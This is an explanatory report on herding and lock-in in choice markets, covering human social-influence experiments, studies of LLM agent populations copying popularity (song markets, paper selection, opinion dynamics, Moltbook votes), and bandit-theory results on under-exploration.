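Van de Rijt also placed other experiments on the graph. In Solomon Asch's studies of conformity in the 1950s, a participant had to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after hearing five to eight confederates of the experimenter give the same obviously wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer 37 per cent of the time, but only 9 per cent of the time when one other person gave the right answer. A wrong answer repeated only 37 per cent of the time cannot keep a majority, even though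 textbooks use that figure to show how strong conformity is and a review of 133 such studies puts Asch's result towards the high end.

Margetts and colleagues showed people petitions with different numbers of signatures. The share willing to sign was 62 per cent when a petition had fewer than 100 signatures and 67 per cent when it had more than a million. Willer and colleagues gave people three glasses of the same wine, one with vinegar added, along with made-up ratings attributed to earlier tasters.

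| Experiment | Option's share of earlier choices | Option's share of next choices |
|---|---|---|
| Asch's lines, wrong answer, nobody dissents | 100% | 37% |
| Asch's lines, wrong answer, one person dissents | 87.5% | 9% |
| Urn guesses, wrong urn, large majority | 90% | 77% |
| Urn guesses, wrong urn, small majority | 64% | 57% |
| Petitions, over a million signatures against under 100 | 99% | 52% |
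| Identical wines, one with better invented ratings | 100% | 66% |
| Wine with vinegar, better invented ratings | 88% | 17% |

Every point lies below the diagonal, but those where everyone has chosen the same option so far are weak evidence that its share will keep falling. A share of 100 per cent can only go down. In the S-shaped example above, choosers facing a unanimous record pick A 94 per cent of the time, which is also below the diagonal, yet A's share settles at 93 per cent. Van de Rijt acknowledges that correction could have stopped before the better option took the lead.

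The urn guesses from the experiments of Goeree and colleagues are closest to the diagonal. A line through the two points has a slope of about 0.77. If that is the weight on past choices, halving the gap takes about 20 times as many choices. This estimate is rough because it rests on two points, but it suggests that self-correction is slow in the setting that best matches the cascade model.

### A false start run to the end

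Van de Rijt needed more choices than the earlier experiments had to see whether the correction finishes. He recruited 5,068 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked each of them seven questions with two possible answers. The questions included choices between two wallpapers, two pieces of modern art, two pieces of music, two film stars running for president, and two environmental measures. He picked pairs that were hard to decide between because the crowd has more influence on such choices. Among people who saw no counts, the less popular answer won between 31 and 41 per cent of choices.

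Most participants saw counts that started out false. The worse answer began with 100 to 138 invented votes, about 93 per cent of the total, and the better one with 7 to 9. The first 100 participants chose the worse answer about half the time, more often than people who saw no counts but far less than 93 per cent of the time. The next 100 chose it somewhat less often. After that, a majority picked the better answer on every question, and in all seven cases it ended up with the larger total, even counting the invented votes.

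This is stronger evidence than the single points in the table, because van de Rijt observed the whole path from a false lead to its disappearance. It also allows a rough estimate of the weight on past choices. People who judge alone pick the worse answer about 37 per cent of the time. Those first 100 participants picked it half the time while its share fell from 93 to about 74 per cent, which implies a weight of around 0.3. At that weight, the gap halves each time the number of choices grows 2.7 times. However, the starting record held only about 125 votes, and a false lead built on 100,000 votes would take about 800 times as many choices to correct.

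### Head starts given at random

Laboratory tasks have low stakes, so field experiments are a useful check. In 2014 van de Rijt, Kang, Restivo and Patil published four, each on a live website. They gave randomly chosen people or projects a small early success and tracked what happened next. The table shows the results given in the news release *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014).

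| Website | Early help | Later success without help | Later success with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (funding for projects) | a donation | 39% got a donation from someone else | 70% |
| Epinions (product reviews) | a "very helpful" rating | 77% rated very helpful within two weeks | 90% |
| Wikipedia | an award for editing | 31% got an award within five months | 40% |
| Change.org (petitions) | 12 signatures | 52% got another signature | 66% |

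The gaps between the helped and unhelped groups lasted as long as the researchers watched. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) reports that Kickstarter projects that received a donation from the experimenters attracted 2.49 further donations on average, compared with 1.11 for those that did not.

Donations after the first added little. In a second Kickstarter test, 32 per cent of projects attracted a donor when the experimenters gave nothing, 74 per cent when they gave one donation, and 87 per cent when they gave four. Only the first increase was statistically significant. Van de Rijt later noted that the donations made no detectable difference to how many projects reached their funding goal. So the first donation seems to get a project noticed or taken seriously, and after that its own appeal matters more.

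The petition result was the weakest of the four. Petitions with the 12 extra signatures later collected 2.32 signatures on average and the others 1.74, a gap that was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, therefore repeated the test with 400 petitions they wrote themselves, all asking American state governments to reduce economic inequality. Each petition received 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures immediately after its launch. These numbers were too low to put a petition on the site's list of popular petitions, so the added signatures could attract more signers only through the number itself.

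Among 400 petitions, those that started with 5 signatures gained an average of 0.47 signatures from people who signed only one petition, and those that started with 59 gained 0.81. The increase was statistically significant but tiny, at about one extra signer for every 150 additional starting signatures. The effect was no longer significant when van de Rijt and colleagues included people who signed several petitions, one of whom signed 321.

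People may correct negative signals faster than positive ones. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment on more than 100,000 comments on a news-sharing website, in which Muchnik and colleagues gave randomly chosen comments a false first vote. A false up-vote attracted more up-votes. A false down-vote attracted more down-votes but even more up-votes, so these comments ended up no worse off than comments the researchers had left alone.

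These field experiments measured how much a head start helps when quality is the same on average. None tested lock-in directly by giving a worse option a head start over a better one.

### Where correction fails

Self-correction requires that people who would prefer the better option can find it, pick it and benefit from it. Van de Rijt names several situations in which they can't, and he tested one in a further version of his experiment. Participants saw only what two randomly chosen predecessors had picked, and the invented early votes counted as predecessors. If both had picked the same answer, the computer recorded that answer without asking anyone. If they had picked different answers, a participant saw both answers, with the counts, and chose one.

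At the starting share of 93 per cent, two random predecessors differ only 13 per cent of the time, so 87 per cent of the choices were automatic. Lock-in also becomes much easier. The two predecessors are a fair sample of past choices, so an even split among the people who see both answers leaves the shares unchanged. The worse answer therefore needs only half of those people to pick it to keep its lead, compared with 93 per cent in the ordinary version. On two of the seven questions, about film stars and environmental measures, 54 and 55 per cent picked the worse answer, and it locked in. Among people who saw no counts, only 40 and 31 per cent had preferred it.

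Limited shelf space works the same way. If a shop stocks only what sold well last year, its customers can't correct last year's mistake. Van de Rijt says that mass media, conversation and scientific citation also show people what is already popular and hide alternatives. A sorted list is a milder restriction. Neighboring songs in Music Lab's lists got nearly equal attention, so a better song could climb the list one place at a time. This works only if people look beyond the first few entries, or if the better option is already close to the top.

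Arthur modelled complementarity, where an option becomes more valuable as more people use it. Unlike restricted access, which hides the better option, complementarity makes that option worth less to anyone who picks it alone. Van de Rijt also puts bank runs in this group, since someone who leaves their money in a bank while everyone else withdraws will lose it, even if the bank was sound to begin with.

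Sanctions against people who deviate can also keep a bad choice in place. In the next phase of the wine tasting, which Willer and colleagues had designed to study this, participants publicly criticised tasters whose ratings had departed from the group's. Some of the critics had presumably doubted the group's ratings themselves. Someone who expects such criticism has a reason to follow the majority even when they are sure it is wrong, so better evidence may not change their public choice.

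Van de Rijt concludes that when a worse option stays on top for a long time, one of these constraints is a likelier cause than a human urge to copy. The evidence supports this for choices between a few options that everyone can inspect. It is weaker for the slow cases, where the weight on past choices is high and no experiment has run long enough to tell a permanent lead from one that would last for years but eventually end.

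### When popularity shapes what people make

All these experiments kept the options fixed. In a real market people also make new products, and they look at what is popular before they start. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 1,008 participants and 128 separate markets of small black-and-white images. Each participant saw up to 12 of the latest images in a market, picked one, changed between 1 and 24 of its 256 pixels, and added the result to the market. Their goal was to make an image that later participants would pick. In half the markets, participants could see how often others had picked each image. Each of these markets was paired with one that started from the same image but showed no counts.

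Markets where participants saw the counts had less varied images and took longer to move away from their starting image. Success was also more unequal, with a Gini coefficient (0 for complete equality, 1 for complete inequality) of 0.69, compared with 0.61 in markets without counts. Participants who saw counts changed fewer pixels, and they were less likely to turn an image into something new and more likely to extend its existing pattern.

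For most of the experiment, outside raters found the images from markets with counts less beautiful and less creative. In the last 12 of the 60 rounds, the difference shrank and may have reversed, though the reversal was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Gautheron and colleagues explain this with a simple model. While an image is poor, most changes improve it, so large changes help. Once it is good, most changes make it worse, so the caution that counts encourage protects it.

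They also estimated how participants had made their picks. Counts led more people to pick a popular image, but most of these people would otherwise have picked at random. The share who picked an image on its merits stayed about the same, which fits the Music Lab finding that popularity mainly guides people who have no opinion yet. The harm came later, when fewer new kinds of image appeared. Self-correction can't help with that because it only moves choices towards the best option that exists. The experiment may understate the problem, since even popular images left the market after 12 rounds.

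## Do AI agents follow popularity more than people do?

Most AI models tested follow popularity more than people do, some of them far more. The strongest models come close to the human level, and agents with their own evidence can copy less than people do. The closest comparison comes from Hashemi and colleagues, who repeated Music Lab in October 2026 with language models as participants.

### Music Lab with language models

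Hashemi and colleagues used 13 models from five developers. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and eight answered directly. Each model populated one world of 1,440 isolated agents and 16 worlds of 720 agents who saw the counts, for a total of 168,480 agents.

Every agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite kinds of music. It saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Agents in the influence worlds saw the counts at both steps, so popularity could affect which songs they read and how they judged them. Hashemi and colleagues call the worlds with randomly ordered lists "weak influence" and those with sorted lists "strong influence".

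One of the two main measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shows how far market shares in an influence world moved from the shares among isolated agents. It is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all songs, where p is a song's share in the influence world and q is its share in isolation. It is zero when the two sets of shares match. Suppose database B wins 60 per cent of isolated choices. The divergence is 0.23 if B ends up with 90 per cent of a market and 0.55 if A does, so the measure rises when a crowd exaggerates the better option's lead and rises further when a crowd reverses it.

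The other measure is unpredictability, the average gap in a song's market share between two worlds. If A took 90 per cent in every world, divergence would be 0.55 but unpredictability would be zero, because the counts would have the same effect on the model each time. When both are high, the counts have led identical populations to different results.

Averaged over the 13 models, divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and about four times under strong influence, when the list was sorted. The ratio fell because sorting increased the agents' divergence by 65 per cent but increased people's by much more. The models differed widely. Non-reasoning models diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. With sorted lists, GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, diverged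 more than eight times as far as GPT-5.

Under strong influence, a song's market share differed between two worlds by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which is more than the average song's entire share of 2.1 per cent. About 57 per cent of recommendations would have had to be moved to other songs to make one world's results match another's, compared with about 7 per cent for two groups of isolated agents. All 13 models were less predictable than people under weak influence, but GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable under strong influence.

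The table shows how well two things predicted a song's market share in the influence worlds. Each figure is a correlation, so 1 would be a perfect match.

| Predictor of market share | People | Reasoning models | Non-reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated choices, weak influence | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Isolated choices, strong influence | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| First 30 choosers, weak influence | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
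| First 30 choosers, strong influence | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

(The last two rows predict only the choices that came after the first 30.)

The choices of the first 30 agents predicted later choices better than those of 1,440 isolated agents for 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and for all 13 under strong influence. If nobody copied, the first 30 would be the worse predictor because they are a smaller sample. For people, early choices were the better predictor only when the list was sorted. The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B with sorted lists, where the first agents' choices set the final ranking. Their correlation with later choices was 0.998, compared with 0.118 for isolated choices.

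Reasoning models did better than this suggests. With sorted lists, the songs that became popular among them matched the choices they made in isolation more closely than they did for people (0.69 against 0.56). Early agents still influenced later ones, but mostly towards songs that the model liked anyway.

Hashemi and colleagues applied van de Rijt's test for self-correction, which checks whether the second half of the choices in a world matches isolated choices more closely than the first half. It did in 15 of the 16 human worlds. Among AI agents, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. GPT-5's market shares under strong influence already correlated at 0.82 with its isolated choices, so it had little to correct. But for Gemma 3 4B or Qwen3-Next 80B, whose correlations were below 0.16, no change means that a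 nearly arbitrary ranking stayed in place.

### How far the comparison with people holds

Hashemi and colleagues took the human figures from the original Music Lab data and did not test people on their own task. The teenagers listened to songs by real bands and decided whether to download them, while the agents read lyrics and decided whether to recommend them. The teenagers could sample as many songs as they liked, but the agents had to pick exactly four. When Hashemi and colleagues raised that number to 12, the average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, though the models stayed in almost the same order. For these reasons, they treat the human data as a rough benchmark, so "nine times" is also a rough comparison.

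Sorted lists also affect people and agents differently. People tend to try whatever is near the top, even when the order is random, whereas most of the models picked evenly from the whole list. People therefore respond partly to position when a list is sorted, so the fourfold gap would underestimate the difference in sensitivity to the counts. The weak-influence comparison avoids this problem, but in it people saw a grid and agents saw a list.

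Each world contained copies of a single model, so only their personas made their tastes differ. A real market mixes models, whose different tastes may or may not weaken a cascade. The run was also too short to show that an error is permanent. But the human worlds lasted about as long, and people had begun to correct their errors by then.

Perhaps the most important limit of the song experiment is that no song was the right answer and agents gained nothing by choosing well. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a trading experiment, first run on finance professionals, in which each trader has a private signal about what an asset is worth. Language models followed their own signal 61 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. Cascades appeared in at most 9 per cent of the models' decisions and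 about 20 per cent of the professionals'. Agents may therefore copy less than people do when they have clear evidence and a definite goal, but agents choosing among 48 song titles have little to go on except the counts.

The herd effect also depends on how agents learn about others' choices. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examines an experiment in which a model read a sentence stating how many agents had picked each answer. When the model instead had to work out the others' views from a round-table discussion, the effect shrank, and in some set-ups it vanished. The paper calls the original effect an artefact. That objection is fair if the aim is to simulate human society, but weaker for markets, where download counts and bestseller badges show popularity explicitly.

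*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar reason not to treat agent populations as stand-ins for people. On 30 tasks built from classic social experiments, the best model scored 0.847 at predicting the direction of an effect but 0.453 at reproducing the effect by playing the participants. A model may correctly predict when people will herd without herding under the same conditions itself.

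### Which papers agents choose to read

Herding was much weaker in a task that gave agents more to read. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, gave 1,000 agents the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model than the GPT-5 in the song experiment. Each agent chose which papers it would read in full, with no limit on the number. The agents formed ten communities of 100, and in five of these they saw how many earlier members had chosen each paper.

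| Outcome | No counts | Counts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Papers chosen per agent | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| Papers that at least one of the 500 agents chose | 90 | 73 |
| Papers that drew 80 per cent of a community's choices | 22.6 | 13.2 |
| Inequality of choices (Gini coefficient) | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Choices that differ between two communities | 9% | 11% |

(The last row compares communities at equal numbers of choices.)

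The counts made agents choosier and concentrated their attention, but they barely changed which papers ranked highest. The rankings with and without counts correlated at 0.95, and one paper was on every agent's list in both conditions. Two communities with counts differed in about 11 per cent of their choices, compared with 57 per cent in the song experiment. Agents could read every abstract before they chose, so they did not need the counts to decide what to look at. The newer model may also explain part of the difference, but the two experiments cannot separate these causes.

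The papers that lost readers were the less popular ones. Seventeen papers that at least one agent would have read without counts had no readers when the counts were visible. The experiment doesn't show lock-in, because it has no measure of which papers are better. The agents' choices correlated only weakly with citations (0.29 without counts and 0.24 with them) and almost not at all with downloads.

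Chupilkin's second experiment gave some papers a random head start. It used 20 papers, each of which 10 to 70 per cent of isolated agents had chosen. In each of 20 new communities of ten agents, half of the papers began with five invented selections and the other half with none. Each paper had the head start in ten communities. Agents chose a paper 60 per cent of the time when it had the head start and 14 per cent when it did not. Each paper appeared both with and without the head start, so differences in merit cannot explain the gap.

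These results allow a rough estimate of the weight on past choices. In the first experiment, a paper that was ten points more popular than usual among a community's first ten agents was about three points more popular among the next 90. Without counts, the gap was 0.2 points. If the response curve is a straight line, a three-point gap implies a weight of about 0.6. The head-start experiment also gives about 0.6, if the five invented selections count as five agents who all chose the paper. Van de Rijt's polls of people implied about 0.3, and the urn experiments about 0.77. At 0.6, an early lead halves once the number of choices has grown five- to sixfold.

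The advantage from a head start rose from 43 points among the first five agents to 48 among the last five. With a straight-line response curve, it would have fallen from about 50 to about 40. An S-shaped curve, the kind that allows lock-in, can produce a rising advantage, but ten agents are too few to tell whether the advantage would have kept rising.

### Measured response curves

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured such curves directly in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They simulated groups of 50 agents, all running on the same model, that chose between two opinions. At each step, the program showed one randomly chosen agent the other 49 agents' opinions and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent had no memory, even of its own last answer. The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, most political and a few trivial,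 such as pizza or pasta.

Let m be the gap between the two camps as a fraction of the group, so that m is 1 when everyone supports A, 0 when the group is evenly split, and −1 when everyone supports B. For almost every model and pair, the probability that the next agent supports A fitted one formula:

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

The number β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning towards A. The curve is S-shaped, and it crosses the diagonal three times if β is above 1 and h, ignoring its sign, is smaller than

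√(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β)) / β.

For a β of 2, the limit is about 0.27. If a model has a β of 2 and a leaning of 0.2, the next agent to join an evenly split group supports A 69 per cent of the time, and the group moves to about 99 per cent A. But if more than about 71 per cent of the group supports B at the start, the group settles at about 94 per cent B, even though the agents have the same leaning.

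More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell inside this region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested the prediction by starting groups with 95 per cent of agents on the side the model did not favour. Groups tended to stay on that side when the opinion pair was inside the region, and moved back to the favoured side when it was outside.

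A temporary push can have the same effect as a bad start. In one test, researchers added 35 agents who always supported B to a group of 50 and later removed them. On a question about gender, the group stayed with B after the added agents were gone. On a choice between renewable and non-renewable energy, where the model had a strong preference, even 225 such agents made no lasting difference.

This is the nearest thing to demonstrated lock-in among AI agents, and it happened even though the agents could change their minds and reduce an opinion's support, while a download count can only rise. Lock-in was probably more likely here than in a real market because the prompt contained only the names of the opinions and a list of who supported them, so the agents had no evidence to weigh against the majority. The measured leaning comes from the fitted curve, and De Marzo and colleagues did not separately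 test what each agent would choose alone.

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, November 2026) tests whether measurements of one agent can predict what a whole network does. The agents decided whether to share a political post after seeing how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. Because a language model with no memory answers the same prompt in the same way whether it is alone or in a crowd, the researchers could measure its response before any cascade. They asked the model 200 times about each combination of post, number of accounts followed (k) and number of those that had shared it (m), and recorded how often it answered yes.

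An agent faces the decision again each time another of its contacts shares the post. The probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is therefore one minus the probability that it refused every time:

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

Here f is the measured probability that an agent shares in a single decision. If an agent shares with probability 0.1 after one contact has, 0.3 after two and 0.6 after three, the chance F that it has shared by the third is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 75 per cent. Given F for every kind of agent, a standard theory of network cascades predicts how far a post will finally spread. The predictions closely matched full simulations with 1,000 LLM agents, including the fraction of initial sharers at which a post suddenly spread across the network.

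The match failed when Baumann and Starnini ignored the number of accounts each agent followed. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post almost never shared it, while one that saw 20 of 100 did so between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. An average curve based only on the fraction therefore mispredicted the cascades, and the error was largest on networks where a few agents had very many contacts. This suggests that agents in product markets would also respond differently to "2 of 10 buyers" and "20 of 100 buyers", so a curve measured with one display may not hold for another.

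The experiment is better evidence about prediction than about lock-in, because agents could not take back a share and had no better post to switch to. Baumann and Starnini used one small model, Mistral 7B, and told it to maximise engagement, which probably made it more likely to share posts. Their method would also work with stronger models, but the numbers would probably be different.

### What stronger models are likely to do

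Hashemi and colleagues found that models herded less if they scored higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, reasoning and work as an agent. The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weak-influence correlation narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score of the 13 models, at 48, and developers have since released stronger models. If the trend continued, those models would herd less than people on the song task.

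The index is a rough guide, though, because it largely separates reasoning models (average score 32) from the others (average 11). Among the non-reasoning models, GPT-4o scored 11, and its popular songs still matched its isolated choices fairly well under strong influence, with a correlation of 0.67. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 21, but its correlation was only 0.32. Less susceptible models also did not reliably correct themselves.

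De Marzo and colleagues found the opposite relation to capability. In each of three model families, the larger model tended to follow the majority more closely than the smaller one, though the difference was pronounced in only one family. They suggest that larger models process the social information in the prompt more accurately. Their experiments also switched off or minimized reasoning and gave the agents only social information to judge by. The two studies' results agree where they overlap. In the song experiment, under strong influence, Gemma 3 27B's choices correlated less with those it made in isolation (0.18) than the smaller Gemma 3 12B's did (0.43).

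Capability and reasoning may help an agent resist the crowd when it has other evidence to weigh, but a capable agent without such evidence may follow the crowd more closely. Real purchases involve both situations. An agent drawing up a shortlist from hundreds of products knows little about them except their popularity, but it can judge each one on its merits once it reads the documentation. Chupilkin's agents could read every abstract, yet a head start of five selections still quadrupled a paper's chances. They ran at a low reasoning setting, so more deliberation might have reduced the effect.

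Greater capability also would not remove the cascades described by Banerjee and Bikhchandani, in which every agent reasons correctly. In the trading experiment, agents that were explicitly told to maximise profit began to cascade when it was profitable, though they missed most of those opportunities. They also made more unprofitable cascade trades than agents without the instructions. A stronger agent might avoid the unprofitable trades and make more of the profitable ones, which would be good for its user, but later agents would then learn less from its choices.

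### Votes on Moltbook

The largest public record of AI agents reacting to one another outside the laboratory comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, with people as spectators. Agents post, comment and vote, and the feed ranks posts by score, so posts with more votes could become more visible and attract still more votes.

Votes on Moltbook are extremely concentrated. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts over 40 days and found that 53.9 per cent of posts and 97.3 per cent of comments had no upvotes. The top 1 per cent of agents received 43.5 per cent of all upvotes on posts, and the Gini coefficient for upvotes on posts was about 0.78. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) studied the first 12 days and found a Gini coefficient of 0.99 for upvotes received per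 account, compared with 0.60 for posts written. The first quarter of accounts to start posting averaged 1,692 upvotes each, and the last quarter averaged 1.9.

Price and colleagues explain why we cannot conclude from these data that early votes attract more votes in a loop. Early accounts had more days to collect votes and faced less competition. They may also have had more skilled operators or received promotion from the platform during its launch. Agents with better posts may have joined sooner. Much of the inequality also comes from a few accounts. Without the top 0.1 per cent, the coefficient falls from 0.99 to 0.84.

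Chupilkin's experiment shows more clearly that concentration alone does not prove a loop. The agents that saw no counts still produced a Gini coefficient of 0.75, because copies of one model liked the same papers. In the song experiment, isolated agents had an average coefficient of 0.45, compared with 0.19 for people choosing alone.

Upvotes on Moltbook may not reflect the agents' judgements. Agents fetch a list of instructions from the site, by default every 30 minutes, and work through it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the list included commenting but not upvoting, and that agents ignored general advice to upvote good posts until it became an explicit step. A post's upvotes correlated moderately with its number of comments (0.32) and hardly at all with its length (0.06). They attribute the correlation with comments to visibility, since posts with early votes rise in the feed and more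 agents see them. This would be a choice loop, but posts that attract comments for any other reason would produce the same correlation. The account with the most karma, the site's reputation score, had written only four posts, so Zerhoudi and colleagues think something other than participation produced such scores.

Some evidence points away from runaway voting among AI agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that upvotes on Moltbook grow more slowly than the size of the discussion, with an exponent of about 0.78. A discussion ten times as large therefore has about six times as many upvotes. On Reddit, a similar site for people, it has about ten times as many.

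The recorded upvote counts also conflict. Price and colleagues recorded 886,840 upvotes on a single post in the first 12 days. Zerhoudi and colleagues covered the same dates and another month, but their highest count was 7,858. Either the later collection missed the most popular posts or the counts had changed by the time it reached them. A security flaw during the launch also left it unclear which accounts belonged to agents and which to people. To show a loop on Moltbook, someone would have to give randomly chosen posts a false first vote and count the votes that followed, as Muchnik and colleagues did on a news site for people.

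## Can agents that see outcomes still settle on the worse option?

Yes, because an option produces outcomes only when someone chooses it. If a good option does badly in its first few trials, agents may stop choosing it, and then nobody finds out that it was good. This can happen even when every agent sees every result.

Researchers study the problem with a model called the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A chooser faces several options with unknown success rates, tries one at a time, and sees only the result of the one it tried. Some trials should go to exploration, which means trying an option that currently looks worse to learn about it. Greedy choice means always taking the option that looks best on current evidence. In this section, an option's quality is its success rate.

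### One unlucky trial

Suppose database A works well in 70 per cent of projects and database B in 50 per cent. Each agent chooses a database for one project and sees every earlier result. The record starts with one trial of each database, and each agent picks the database with the higher success rate so far.

The probability that A fails its first trial and B succeeds is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. In that case, A's average is 0, while B's average always stays above 0 because it has already succeeded once. Every later agent therefore picks B, and A never gets a second trial.

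In another 15 per cent of markets, both first trials fail. The agents then pick at random until one database succeeds, and they stay with that one for good. That database is B five times in twelve, which brings the chance of settling permanently on B to 21 per cent. Some markets that begin with two successes also end up on B.

The agents would do a little better if they did not treat one failure as proof that A never works. Suppose they start by thinking that every success rate is equally likely and update by Bayes' rule. After the unlucky start, they estimate A's rate at 1/3 and B's at 2/3. They will return to A if their estimate for B drops to 1/3, but in about four out of five such markets it never drops that far, and nobody tries A again.

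No agent makes a mistake by avoiding A, because each estimates that trying it would halve its own chance of success, and only later agents would benefit from what it learned. Publishing private evidence would correct a wrong cascade, but here the agents already publish everything, and nobody has produced the evidence they need.

### How common failure is

A longer starting record may reduce the chance of failure only slowly. The chance that A fails ten trials in a row is about six in a million, but A can lose after a less extreme start. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proved that if the record begins with N trials of each option, and the two options are close in quality, the chance that greedy choosers never pick the better one is at least a constant divided by √N. A hundred times as many early trials may reduce the chance of failure only to a tenth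 of what it was.

Agents settle on the worse option if the better option's average after N trials falls below some threshold and the worse option's average stays above that threshold from then on. An average of N trials is typically off by something like 1/√N, so if the gap in quality is no bigger than that, the better option falls below the threshold fairly often. The chance that the worse option's average stays above the threshold is proportional to the distance between its true rate and the threshold, which is also about 1/√N.

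The chance of settling on the worse option falls quickly once the gap between the options is larger than the typical error in estimating them. A few dozen trials of each database are usually enough to tell a success rate of 0.7 from one of 0.5, but telling 0.51 from 0.50 takes around 10,000 trials of each. Greedy choosers are therefore most likely to go wrong when the options are nearly equal and each wrong choice loses little. The total loss still grows in proportion to the number of agents.

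A new product faces a further obstacle because it has no record. Suppose agents expect an incumbent to succeed 70 per cent of the time and a newcomer 50 per cent, and these expectations are right on average. Banihashem and colleagues proved that the chance of no agent ever trying the newcomer is at least the difference between the two rates, 20 per cent, however many agents arrive.

The agents' estimate of the incumbent's advantage starts at 0.2. Each result moves it up or down, but rational updating keeps its average over all possible histories at 0.2. In histories where someone eventually tries the newcomer, the estimate has fallen to zero or below by that time, so the average of 0.2 must come entirely from histories where nobody does. Since the advantage can never be more than 1, the probability that nobody ever tries the newcomer must be at least 0.2.

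In some of these markets the newcomer is worse, and the agents lose nothing by ignoring it. But if newcomers are sometimes excellent regardless of the incumbent's rate, the expected loss again grows in proportion to the number of agents.

### How much exploration is enough

Agents explore without meaning to if they are optimistic about options they know little about. In Banihashem and colleagues' model, an optimistic agent gives each option the score

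average + √(η / n),

where n is the number of trials and η sets the degree of optimism. Scores stop at 1. With η = 1, database A scores 1 after its single failure, so it soon gets another trial. Agents abandon A for good only if its score drops below 0.5, which is where B's score ends up. That takes five failures in a row, or a comparably bad run later on, and has a probability of less than 1 per cent.

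The chance of failure shrinks exponentially as η rises, but it stays above zero for any fixed η, so with enough agents the expected loss still grows in proportion to their number. To prevent this, η has to grow with the logarithm of the number of agents. The rule is then a version of the standard upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, and its total loss grows only logarithmically.

Even if only a small random share of agents is optimistic, they try the better option often enough to build up its record, and the others see the record and switch. A smaller share takes longer to do this, but the loss from the delay doesn't grow with the number of agents who come later. Pessimism, which means rating an option lower because little is known about it, does not help. Banihashem and colleagues proved the same lower limit on the chance of failure for pessimists as for greedy choosers.

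All these agents choose once and leave. An agent that makes several choices has a private reason to explore, because an early discovery can improve its later choices. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) examines whether this is enough to keep agents from settling on the worse option. Each agent, such as a person trying several prompts on an AI system or a customer shopping repeatedly in one marketplace, makes m choices in a row and plans them as well as possible. The paper proves that for any fixed m there is still a positive chance that the agents give up on the better option after a limited number of trials. This holds whether an agent cares about its total, best or worst result, as long as each trial takes a little effort.

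An agent tries a doubtful option only if a run of successes could put that option ahead while the agent still has choices left. Suppose agents estimate B's success rate at 1/2, and A has failed its first three trials. If they started out thinking every rate equally likely, they estimate A's rate at 1/5. An agent with three choices has no reason to try A, because two successes would raise that estimate only to 3/7 before its last choice. For an agent with ten choices, the same argument requires A to fail its first ten trials. The proof's lower bound on the probability of settling on the worse option shrinks exponentially with m, the number of choices each agent makes, but how fast the true probability shrinks is an open question.

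This suggests that a company whose agent makes thousands of similar purchases and remembers how they turned out would have good reason to explore for itself, while an agent that buys one item for one person would not.

Greedy choosers can learn well when users' needs differ enough. Some users will then pick A for their own reasons, and others can learn from their results. Researchers have proved that this variety can replace deliberate exploration, under strong assumptions about how one user's results relate to another's. Many agents running on the same model with similar instructions would probably provide less of this variety, although their users' needs would still differ.

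### Do language models explore?

A language model that faces the same choice many times should explore, because it can use what it learns in later rounds. Experiments suggest that models often explore too little even when choices repeat.

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent choose which of two peers would answer an arithmetic question, 50 times in a row. One peer answered correctly 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. The agent did not know these rates, but it could see how often it had used each peer and how well each had done. Choi and colleagues ran the test 30 times each with GPT-5, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

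With all three models, in most runs the agent used the better peer either almost every time or almost never. It usually settled on a peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it. The UCB algorithm, which Choi and colleagues ran for comparison, chose the better peer in most rounds.

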